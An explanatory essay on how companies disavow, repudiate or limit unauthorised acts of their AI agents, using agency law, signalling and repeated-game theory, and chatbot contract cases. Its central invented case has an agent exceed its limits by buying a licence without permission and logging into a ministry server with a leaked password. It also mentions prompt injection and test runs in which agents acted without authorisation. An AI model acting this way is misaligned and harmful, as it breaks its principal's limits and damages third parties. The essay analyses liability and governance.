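# How principals disavow or limit unauthorised acts of their AI agents

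## What does it mean to disavow an act of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools, online accounts or machines, with little human direction at each step. The person, company or government on whose behalf it acts is its principal. When an agent does something to an outsider that its principal did not want, the principal may disavow the act by acknowledging the agent as its own but stating that nobody ordered or approved what it did. Governments and companies have long disavowed acts by their soldiers, officials and employees in this way, and the practice has recently extended to AI agents. In October 2026 three United States agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents".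 National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these as incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set.

An invented case illustrates the terms. A market-research company runs an AI agent that gathers trade statistics. One evening an analyst asks it for a table of import permits, by product, for twelve countries. Eleven publish the figures, but the twelfth country's trade ministry publishes only yearly totals. The agent writes to the ministry's data office, from a mailbox the company set up for it under the name "Data Purchasing", and accepts a licence to the full records for €40,000. The data office replies that delivery will take ten days, but the analyst wants the table by morning, so the agent keeps searching. It finds a ministry employee's password in a public code repository, logs in to the ministry's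 server, copies the permit records and finishes the table. Nobody at the company knew that the server existed.

The same server holds drafts of the ministry's position in a trade negotiation. The ministry's security staff notice the login the next day and trace it to the company, whose home government is on the other side of the negotiation. The company and ministry are fictional, but the situation is plausible. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security firm's co-founder, lists Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms among the outside systems that developers' agents affected in 2026.

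### Three parties and two kinds of authority

The company is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the ministry is the other side, the outsider whom the act affects. Computer scientists usually model only an agent and whoever sets its goal. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that agency law has always considered a third party as well. Disavowal makes sense only when there is a third party, because it is a message to that party, here the ministry.

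The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. An AI system is not an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person and does not consent, but the legal vocabulary still fits the situation better than any other.

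The scope of an agent's actual authority is the set of acts that its principal has permitted, expressly or by implication. Implied permission covers a lot, because nobody can list every step. Open Casebook, a free legal textbook, gives the example of a person who asks a friend to repair the brakes on a car. The friend presumably doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, and ordering brake parts seems fine too, but opening a laboratory to invent better brakes does not. Similarly, the company's agent could read any public page of the ministry's website without further permission, but no sensible reading of "find the permit figures" would allow it to use a stranger's password. If we also suppose that the company's written rules for the agent forbid purchases, it had no actual authority to buy the licence either.

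An agent has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes that it may act, and that belief is based on something the principal said or did. The ministry's data office saw a company address and the name "Data Purchasing", both supplied by the company, and could reasonably conclude that the sender was allowed to purchase data. If the agent had made up the name itself, the belief would not be based on anything the company did, and the argument for apparent authority would be much weaker. Apparent authority is hardly relevant to the login, because no ministry official let the agent in based on what the company said.

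### Four things a principal may say

The company now has to write to the ministry. It could make any of the following statements, the last of which it could have made long before the incident.

| Statement | What the company would write | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "The agent that entered your server was not ours." | Whose agent acted |
| Disavowal | "It was ours, but nobody here ordered or approved the login." | Whether the principal wanted the act |
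| Repudiation | "The agent had no power to buy for us, so the licence does not bind us." | The legal effect of the act |
| Limit on authority | "Our agent reads public pages. It may not buy anything or log in anywhere." | What the agent may do in future |

Disavowal, repudiation and denial are distinct, though ordinary English blurs them and Merriam-Webster gives "repudiate" as a synonym for *disavow*. A company can disavow the login and still pay for the damage without argument, and it can repudiate the licence without taking a position on who gave the agent which instructions. It cannot both deny and disavow the same act, because disavowing an act starts with admitting that the agent did it. That admission may give the ministry the one fact it could not prove.

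A disavowal is also not a legal defence on its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that principals trying to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed, or that the agent went beyond its authority. Those arguments belong with denial and repudiation. It is unclear how well the second argument works for AI agents. The paper quotes the share prospectus of the AI developer Anthropic, in which the company warns investors that the law has not settled when an AI agent's actions bind the user or the business that deployed it.

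A company limits its agent's authority before any dispute arises, but denies, disavows or repudiates an act afterwards, when it has a strong incentive to shade the truth. A limit can also remove apparent authority. If the data office had read beforehand that the agent may not buy anything, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent was authorised to do so. The company's internal rule against purchases does not have this effect, because the data office never saw it.

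Later conduct can also undermine a disavowal. Suppose the company tells the ministry that it never approved the login, then sells the finished table to its clients. Keeping the benefits of an unauthorised act can amount to approving it, just as words can. Lawyers call this later approval ratification.

### Three claims inside a disavowal

When a company tells a ministry "It was ours, but we did not order this", the ministry will hear three claims: that nobody ordered the act, that the act fell outside the agent's authority, and that the company can now stop the agent. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

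The October guidance counts an act as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. An agent that follows a command hidden in a web page (a prompt injection) is therefore acting on instructions, though not its principal's. If a rival planted the command, the company's statement that it gave no order is true, and the ministry should look for the rival. Other cases are less clear. The analyst may have written "get the full figures, whatever it takes", or the engineers may have watched the agent use leaked passwords in tests and left it running because it finished more jobs that way. Nobody gave an order in the second case either, but few ministries would consider the statement honest. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that without internal logs, an outsider cannot distinguish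 insufficient testing from knowing recklessness or a calculated trade-off.

Whether someone ordered an act is separate from whether the act was within scope. If an analyst with no power to approve break-ins told the agent to break in, the act would have been ordered but would still fall outside what the company allows. If the company had instead given the agent standing permission to use any password it finds, this login would have been within scope even though nobody ordered it.

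The question is harder when the written rules and the software settings disagree. Suppose the company's policy restricted the agent to public pages, but its network settings let the agent connect to anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the scope configured in the software as the technical form of the agent's authority, which would count against the company here. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* says instead that permission to use a tool does not authorise every use of it, so an agent that may compare offers may still have no permission to place an order. The second view seems closer to agency law, under which authority depends on what the principal wished, as reasonably understood. Technical access alone does not show that the company wanted the agent to use it. But the ministry can check the settings much more easily than it can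 establish what the company wanted, so a company that relies on its policy document will need to explain why its settings allowed more.

The claim about control concerns the present and the future, so it can become false within days, and a company can easily make it too early. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The October guidance asks operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme case, loss of control,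 in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. If the company cannot stop its agent, the other two claims will do little to reassure the ministry.

Even if all three claims are true, the company may still owe the ministry the cost of cleaning up its server, because the test for liability for harm differs from the test for authority to make a deal. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The company's agent broke in to finish the company's table, so a court that treated it like an employee would probably make the company pay, regardless of the rules on passwords.

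Whether courts should treat an AI agent like an employee is open to dispute. *Agents Aren't Agents* calls the scope-of-employment doctrine a poor fit, because judges look for things like drunkenness or a private motive to decide that an employee was acting for themselves, and software rarely shows anything comparable. The paper finds it more natural to count every deviation as within the scope of employment and hold the provider fully responsible, which is harsher on companies than the ordinary doctrine. Liability can also arise without the employee analogy. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a company can be at fault for releasing an agent without adequate limits.

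Riedl and Desai explain that such rules exist because outsiders would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and refuse the losses.

Payment does not determine how the ministry responds. It may take the money and still bar the company from the country, or it may conclude that the company's home government was behind the login and retaliate in kind. It may also believe the disavowal and drop the matter before anyone has paid.

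### How an AI agent differs from a disobedient employee

A company that disavows an employee's act can dismiss the employee, sue them for its losses and report them to the police. The law relies on being able to hold human agents responsible in such ways. They have a duty to stay within their actual authority, and in an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent who spends $150 on a delivery with a $100 limit may have to pay the extra $50. An outsider who loses money because an agent exceeded their authority can also sue the agent. An AI agent has no money to take and cannot be imprisoned. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registry for AI agents, add that penalising the software after the event has not been shown to affect what it does next. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who doubts that the rewards, penalties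 and oversight that work on people will work on AI agents.

When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed him, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the submission remarkable and rejected it. If the intruder in our case had been human, the ministry would have had a second defendant and could have seen that person suffer for the act. Because an AI agent cannot take that role, any loss meant to impress the ministry has to fall on the company.

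When an employee breaks into a server, the ministry learns little about the employee's colleagues. But suppose the agent had divided its task among twelve copies of itself, one for each country. All twelve have the same training and instructions, and any of them may encounter a locked server before the company has read the ministry's first email. Blycha and colleagues note that the responsible person may not even know that a copy exists. A disavowal that covers one login by one copy does not account for the other eleven. Even if those eleven behave well, that is weak evidence of what the software will do next, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. According to Eurasia Review, unauthorised real-world actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026 tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with some safeguards deliberately off.

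An agent's goals also come partly from people the principal has never met. One firm trains the model, another may host it, a third may add tools and standing instructions, and the user's request comes last. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that is told to buy a record player and passes over the cheapest seller because a more expensive one opposes cruelty to animals. Nobody asked the agent to consider this, but it fits values the model acquired in training. Training that rewarded finished tasks might similarly have left the company's agent with a habit of working around obstacles. Employees also bring their characters to work, but no supplier produced those characters and sold them to many other employers. When the company writes that "nobody ordered this", it can speak only for its own instructions.

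The company can have better evidence of its instructions than an employer would. A manager can hint at a break-in over lunch and leave no record. The instructions that reach an AI agent are mostly text: the standing instructions, the analyst's request, and the results that each tool returned. A company that keeps all of this text can show the ministry what people told the agent that evening. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that firms under threat of liability may prefer to discard such logs. Even a complete log would not show what the engineers knew, when they switched the agent on, about how it tended to behave.

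## Why would the other side believe a disavowal?

The company wrote to the ministry that nobody ordered the login. That may well be true, but the company would have written much the same letter if it had sent its agent to copy the negotiating drafts, so the letter alone does little to help the ministry tell the two cases apart. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing directly by making it.

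Cheap talk can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing.

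The company's disavowal is like Sally's claim when she wants the better-paid job regardless, since innocent and guilty companies both want the ministry to conclude that nobody gave the order. Other parts of the letter may deserve more trust. An innocent company wants the leaked password changed as much as the ministry does, so it has no reason to lie about where the agent found it. The two sides' interests overlap only partly on the number of copied files. The company would like to understate the damage somewhat, but if it understates it badly, the ministry may leave a security flaw unfixed and the company may have to pay for the next intrusion too. In Crawford and Sobel's model of this situation, described by Farrell and Rabin, a speaker with a mild incentive to exaggerate can be believed about rough sizes but not exact ones. The ministry might therefore trust "hundreds of files, not the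 whole archive" more than "312 files".

People also lie less than pure self-interest would predict. In the experiment reported in *Money Talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2015), senders could back up a free message by destroying some of their own money. They preferred free messages, which tended to break down only as the interests of sender and receiver moved apart. Some senders then began to destroy money. A model in which people dislike lying fitted the results best. So the ministry shouldn't ignore the letter, but it should expect free messages to work badly in a trade dispute, where the two sides' interests conflict.

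### How far should the ministry change its mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this more precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before hearing from the company the ministry thinks there is a 30% chance someone ordered the login. It expects 95% of guilty companies to disavow such an act, since a few would stay silent or boast, and 100% of innocent ones. It then asks to see the agent's instructions and logs. It expects 5% of the guilty companies that disavowed to agree, and 80% of the innocent ones. The other 20% of innocent companies refuse because they have trade secrets or clients to protect.

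It helps to imagine 1,000 such incidents.

| What the ministry knows | Deliberate acts | Unordered acts | Chance that the act was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the login happened | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The company disavowed it | 285 | 700 | about 29% |
| The company disavowed it and opened its records | about 14 | 560 | about 2.5% |
| The company disavowed it and refused to open them | about 271 | 140 | about 66% |

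The disavowal changes the ministry's estimate of the probability that the company is guilty by only one percentage point, whereas the company's answer to the request for records raises or lowers it a lot. To update the odds of guilt, the ministry multiplies them by the rate at which guilty companies take an action divided by the rate at which innocent companies take it. For the disavowal that ratio is 0.95, which is so close to 1 that the odds hardly change. For opening the records it is 0.05 divided by 0.8, or one sixteenth.

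The result depends heavily on the guesses. If lawyers advised nearly every company to keep its records closed, and only 10% of innocent companies opened them, a refusal would leave the ministry's estimate of the chance that the company is guilty at about 30%, where it began. Opening the records would lower it only to about 17%. If innocent companies agreed as often as in the original example, but 40% of guilty companies could alter their logs and then agree too, the estimate after a company agreed would also be 17%. Guilty companies will try this once they learn that open records win trust, so the value of the offer depends on whether an outsider can detect altered logs.

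### When is retaliation worth it?

The ministry does not need certainty to act. Let *p* be the probability that the company ordered the login. Let *B* be what the ministry gains by answering a deliberate act, for example by deterring the next one, and let *C* be what it loses by punishing an accident, including any retaliation from a company or government that feels wronged. If the ministry retaliates, it has a chance *p* of gaining *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of losing *C*. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile when

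*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%. The ministry should hold back after the disavowal, when *p* is 29%, but it would also have held back at 30%, so the letter does not change its decision. It should retaliate if the company refuses to open its records. If punishing an innocent company would do three times as much harm as answering a guilty one would do good, the threshold rises to 75% and even a refusal does not justify retaliation.

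Suppose instead that *B* is three times *C*. The threshold is then 25%, and a ministry with only the letters as evidence should retaliate against all 985 companies that disavowed, 700 of them innocent. If it asked for records and punished only the companies that refused, it would punish 140 innocent companies and spare about 14 guilty ones. Innocent companies as a group therefore benefit greatly from requests for records, even though the 140 that refuse are punished for something nobody ordered.

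The threshold also differs between responses. Blocking the company's accounts for a week does little harm if the company is innocent, so *C* is small and the ministry may reasonably do it at a probability of 5 or 10%. Expelling the company or breaking off the trade talks requires much more confidence. So a principal whose access is suspended can't infer that the other side thinks it is lying. The formula describes only what a calculating ministry would do. Experiments on retaliation are needed to find out what people do in practice.

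### Signals that cost something

If words are weak because a guilty company can say them as easily as an innocent one, the company needs to do something that would hurt it more if it were guilty. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a state's leaders can make their intentions credible to other states. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face later if they break their word, typically punishment by voters at home for backing down.

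Fearon was writing about threats and commitments, where the aim is to show resolve. A company that disavows an act wants to show the absence of hostile intent, and this changes which costs are useful. Suppose the company sinks costs by shutting down every copy of the agent for a month, before the ministry has asked for anything, and loses €2 million in sales. This is persuasive if a guilty company would have used the agent to spy, because that company would lose its spying operation as well as its sales. Giving €2 million to charity would be much less persuasive, because a company secretly backed by a government could afford the donation more easily than an honest one.

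To tie its hands, the company could sign a contract to pay the ministry €5 million if an outside examiner ever finds that someone ordered the login. An innocent company would expect to pay nothing unless the examiner made a mistake. A guilty company's expected cost is €5 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance is 10%, the expected cost is €500,000, which the company may gladly accept if the drafts are worth more. At 60%, it is €3 million. A penalty clause therefore adds little credibility to a disavowal unless it is backed by a serious investigation.

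In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A company that ties its hands over an AI agent runs a similar risk. Suppose it stakes its money and reputation on a promise that none of its agents will ever enter the ministry's systems again. Because it can't fully predict its software, it may break the promise by accident and look like a liar even if it was honest. It is safer for the company to stake them on a claim about the past, such as what its staff told the agent, than on what the agent will do next.

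Real signals rarely fit only one of Fearon's two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops fits both, since a state pays for it whatever happens and also becomes more likely to win a war. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Opening the records also fits both types, because the company exposes its trade secrets immediately and will suffer later if the examiner finds an order. Slantchev's result gives the ministry a reason not to assume that a company must be honest because it has accepted a loss.

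*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost and tests all four. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults online about a country that threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings and, for each kind of cost, an example of something the market-research company might do that involves it.

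| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What the company might do | Score at cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, with no refund | Shut the agent down for a month | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Sign the penalty contract | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Over time, whatever happens | Pay for an outside monitor for three years | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
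| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Leave a deposit, returned if the examiner finds no order | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost of any of the first three kinds made a signal no more credible than a free one. Only the refundable cost helped at that level. Quek suggests that a small signal can reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. If the same holds for disavowals, a company that offers the ministry two pages of selected logs may do no better than one that offers nothing, and a modest deposit may be a better use of the same money. It is far from certain that the same holds, because his participants were judging threats between unnamed countries, and the scenario involved no apologies.

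### How one mistake can echo

So far the ministry has made a single decision, but it may deal with the company for years, and then how each side reacts to the other's reactions matters a great deal. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect (take advantage of the other). *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses typical payoffs: each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

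A well-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It works well until a player makes a mistake. The table shows what happens when the company's agent breaks in during round 2, against the company's wishes, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategies | Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
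| Both play tit for tat | Ministry | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| | Company | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Both play contrite tit for tat | Ministry | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| | Company | C | D (mistake) | C | C | C | C |
| Both play contrite tit for tat, but the company never learns of the login | Ministry | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| | Company | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |

Under plain tit for tat, the ministry punishes the company in round 3, the company punishes the ministry for that in round 4, and they keep taking turns. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, note that a second mistaken defection makes this worse, because both players then defect forever.

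Contrite tit for tat ends the cycle by keeping track of who is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player who defects in response to such a defection stays in good standing. Each player cooperates unless provoked. After the break-in the company is in bad standing, so it cooperates in round 3 while the ministry punishes it, and it does not retaliate. By round 4 both are in good standing again. Each player has earned 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, instead of the 6 they would have earned without the mistake.

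Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared contrite tit for tat with other strategies in tournaments and simulations that included random errors. It was the most effective at restoring cooperation quickly without exposing itself to exploitation when the other players had adapted to errors. A generous version of tit for tat, which lets some defections pass, was highly effective against players that had not adapted.

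Contrition can work even if the ministry doesn't believe the disavowal. In the table, the ministry punishes the company once, whether or not the login was an accident, and stops because the company accepts the punishment quietly. A company that can't prove its innocence can still end the quarrel by accepting a temporary ban without complaint or asking its home government not to impose a counter-ban.

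But both sides have to agree on what happened. Herrera and Kydd distinguish mistakes in carrying out a decision, which both sides recognise afterwards, from acts that the two sides perceive differently. Contrition can repair only the first kind. In the last part of the table, the company never learns that its agent broke in, so it sees the ministry's ban as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 4. The ministry regards this as a second offence. Each side believes that it is in good standing and is owed an apology. The same thing happens if the agent only read a public page and the ministry mistakes this for a break-in. The ministry can't detect its error, so it punishes an innocent company, which sees no reason to accept the punishment.

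AI agents make such disagreements more likely, since a principal may not find out what its agent did until days after the other side has responded. The two sides may also agree on every line of the log but disagree about whether the act was wrong, for instance if the agent used a link that the ministry had left open by mistake. In a comparable example from Herrera and Kydd, the sequence of events that led to the First World War is not seriously disputed, but the Allies took Germany's invasion of Belgium as the start of the war and Germany took Russia's mobilisation.

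Their own remedy is to stop requiring atonement. In their computer tournaments, when players saw the past differently, strategies that required atonement did worse than strategies that didn't. One of the successful strategies returns to cooperation after a round in which both sides have punished each other, regardless of who started it. Another, tit for two tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row. Under that strategy, the ministry would let a single login pass, and no quarrel would begin. But a company that breaks in every second round is never punished, and it averages 4 points a round while the ministry averages 1.5.

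Contrition can be exploited too if the prize is large enough. With the usual payoffs, a company that breaks in on purpose and then accepts its punishment gets 5 points over two rounds, compared with 6 for honest cooperation. But if the negotiating drafts are worth 8 points, breaking in and apologising beats cooperating, and the company can do it repeatedly. Game theorists usually rule this out by assumption, but the ministry can't. When an agent has taken something very valuable, one proportionate punishment may therefore be too little.

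### Do accepted disavowals reward carelessness?

The main objection to forgiving principals who disavow their agents' acts is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else bears the losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's agent has a 20% chance each year of breaking into someone's server, and that each break-in does €1 million of damage. Better controls would cost €60,000 a year and cut the chance to 5%. They would prevent €150,000 of expected damage a year, so the company ought to buy them. But if it can escape liability for every break-in by sending a letter of disavowal, it saves €60,000 a year by not buying them.

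Hinting that an agent should do something wrong is worse than failing to supervise it. A manager who wants the agent to break in and get the drafts can give it broad access and an ambitious target, then avoid asking how it meets that target. The company keeps the benefit if nobody notices the break-in, and the manager can truthfully say that no one ordered it if somebody does. Making such acts easier to disavow makes this arrangement more attractive.

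The usual reply is that the company may still have to pay for the damage, even if the ministry believes its disavowal. If the company owes €1 million for each break-in whether or not anyone ordered it, buying the controls cuts its expected bill by €150,000 a year and saves it €90,000 after the cost of the controls. This rule also gives the company one less reason to lie, because it no longer saves money by claiming that the act was unordered.

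I find this reply convincing for carelessness but only partly convincing for hints.

 

If the drafts are worth €10 million to the company's home government and the ministry's measurable loss is €1 million, the company can cover that loss in full and still profit. Having to pay makes the company take ordinary care, but deterring deliberate acts requires a penalty larger than the damage. The ministry can't apply such a penalty fairly without knowing whether someone wanted the break-in. It also learns little from the payment, because a guilty company would make it too.

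Charging a company for every act it disavows creates another problem, because the company may deny that the agent was its own. If admitting ownership means a €1 million bill and a denial has an even chance of being discovered, the company will be tempted to deny it unless the penalty for a discovered denial is more than €2 million. In general, that penalty has to exceed the ordinary bill divided by the chance of discovery. Ministries that want companies to come forward should therefore punish concealment much more severely than the unauthorised act itself.

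### Why each repeated disavowal is worth less

Suppose the company opened its records after the first login, which lowered the ministry's suspicion to 2.5%. A year later another of its agents breaks in, and the company sends the same disavowal letter, as it does after every incident. Assume that an innocent company has such an incident in 5% of years and that a company that spies through its agents is caught in 50% of years. Each new incident then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, while each new letter multiplies them by 0.95. The ministry's suspicion rises to about 20% after the second break-in and to about 70% after a third. If its threshold for retaliating is 50%, the ministry should hold back in the second year and retaliate in the third.

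This calculation treats the incidents as independent, which they may not be. If twelve copies of the agent share a fault and all break into servers on the same night, the ministry learns little more about the company's intentions than it would from one break-in. Incidents after the company knew about the fault are much more damaging, because the company has had the chance to fix the software and leaving it running begins to look deliberate.

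Opening the records again would help the company more than sending another letter. If each opening were as hard to fake as the first, the ministry's suspicion would stay below 3%. The relationship might still fail, because the ministry also cares whether its server will be safe next year. After three break-ins that nobody ordered, it has good reason to think the company cannot control its agents, and it may therefore bar them even if it believes every disavowal.

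## When does private law let a principal refuse to answer for its agent?

The ministry can decide whether to believe the company, but if the two cannot agree about money, a court will decide whether the company must pay for the licence its agent accepted and the damage its agent did. A judge may fully accept the disavowal and still order the company to pay, because neither contract law nor accident law depends mainly on what the principal wanted.

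A principal has its best chance of avoiding responsibility for its agent's acts in contract law. Suppose a furniture shop runs a sales chatbot on its website and has instructed it never to give a discount. A customer looking at a €1,000 sofa mentions that a rival is cheaper. The chatbot offers her 40% off and sends a payment link for €600, which she pays. The manager finds the order the next morning and wants to cancel it.

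### Did the chatbot have authority?

The chatbot had no actual authority to give the discount, because a plain prohibition rules out implied permission. Principals who give vaguer instructions have a weaker argument that their agent lacked authority. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers whether an agent told by a user to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment may use any platform it likes. A user who sets such a broad goal will struggle to show afterwards that a particular deal fell outside it.

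However, apparent authority depends on what the customer could see, and she never saw the shop's instructions. The shop put the chatbot on its own website, under its name, and let it quote prices and issue payment links. Shops often give discounts, and 40% off a sofa is not unusual. She could reasonably believe the chatbot was allowed to offer it, so the shop probably has to sell at €600. This seems fair because the shop, unlike the customer, could have tested the chatbot.

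Her belief has to be reasonable, which protects the shop from absurd bargains. If she had told the chatbot to agree to whatever she typed next, and then typed that the sofa costs €1, she could hardly claim she believed the shop approved.

The shop could also have told customers about the limit in advance. A notice beside the chat window saying that the chatbot cannot agree to discounts would make it unreasonable for customers to rely on a discount it offered. The same notice would probably do much less if it were buried in terms that hardly anyone reads. And if the shop honours the chatbot's discounts for months despite the notice, customers may reasonably conclude that the notice is out of date. When the buyer is also software, a digital credential can give it the same warning.

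Even if the chatbot had neither kind of authority, the shop can lose its defence by ratifying the sale. If the manager sees the discount and ships the sofa anyway, the shop has approved the sale and cannot later demand the other €400. The shop also cannot approve only part of the bargain by keeping the €600 as a part payment and rejecting the discount.

Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, which makes it hard to apply to a business that runs largely on software. The shop's payment system took the money, and its warehouse system may have booked a van, before any person knew about the discount. Under the ordinary rule, the shop ratifies nothing until someone with the power to approve the sale learns what happened. It must then act quickly, because keeping the money for a month looks like approval.

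The market-research company faces the same problem with its €40,000 licence. It has ten days before the ministry's data office delivers the records, and if it objects in that time, it avoids ratifying the purchase. It may still owe the money, because if its agent had apparent authority, the contract exists even without ratification. But if the data office has not yet done any work, it may be willing to release the company from the contract.

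### What changes if the chatbot is only a tool?

All these rules were made for people. The Restatement's official commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent, and gives its malfunctions the same consequences as those of any other instrument. Riedl and Desai still use agency law as a guide to what AI agents should do, but they warn against equating software with a human agent.

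Treating the chatbot as a tool is often worse for the shop than treating it as an agent. The shop can't argue that the chatbot exceeded its authority, because a tool has none. The chatbot's offer becomes the shop's own offer, as if the shop had printed the wrong price on a label, and the shop has to argue that it made a mistake.

The two approaches usually give the same result for the sofa. In American law, a party that made a serious mistake can often escape a contract if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, so the shop would be held to the 40% discount but not to the €1 sale. The results can differ when the software created the misleading impression, for example if the market-research agent had invented the name "Data Purchasing". The company would then have a good defence under agency law, but not if the agent is treated as just its tool, because the invented name would be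 the company's own statement.

American legislation on electronic contracts tends to treat software agents as tools. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 9 of the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments say this includes acts done through an "electronic agent", which they describe as a tool. Section 14 lets two such programs form a contract even if no human knew of it or read the terms.

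Section 10, enacted in the West Virginia Code as *Effect of change or error*, covers mistakes but mostly protects people who deal with machines. Suppose a customer who wants one sofa types 11, and the shop's chatbot gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can undo the mistake if, once she learns of it, she promptly tells the shop that she did not mean to order 11 sofas, follows reasonable instructions for returning what she received and has not benefited from it. The shop can prevent this by adding a confirmation screen.

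The shop cannot use that rule to avoid honouring a discount its own chatbot offered by mistake. The drafters treated errors by an electronic agent as system errors and left them to other rules. One of these applies if both sides agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors. A party that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of an erroneous record if the other party did not follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. Without such an agreement, the shop can rely only on its contract and the general law of mistake.

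Information bought by mistake is harder to return than physical goods. The drafters' comments count mere access to information as a benefit, so a person who has already received it cannot use section 10 to undo the deal.

### Air Canada and the cost of a wrong answer

A customer may not even need a contract to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought return flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied within a week of the first purchase. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

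In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people. It also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal member found that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, or to check them against each other. The airline also relied on its tariff, which contains its contractual terms, but failed to prove that defence because it never supplied the relevant part.

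The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages (C$812.02 with interest and fees) for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It therefore did not need to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules.

The sofa customer could make the same claim if a court let the shop cancel. Suppose she turned down a rival's sofa at €700 because of the chatbot's offer, and the rival now charges €900. She could ask for her €600 back and for the €200 she lost by relying on the shop.

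Business Law Today rightly notes that this was not a court decision. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Still, a company that invites the public to ask its chatbot questions would find the tribunal's reasoning hard to avoid. The correct policy was only one click away, so the case also shows why a notice of limits has to be where the customer will see it.

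### Who made the mistake when two programs trade?

The law of mistake is much harder to apply when both sides act through software. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm whose program placed orders on it.

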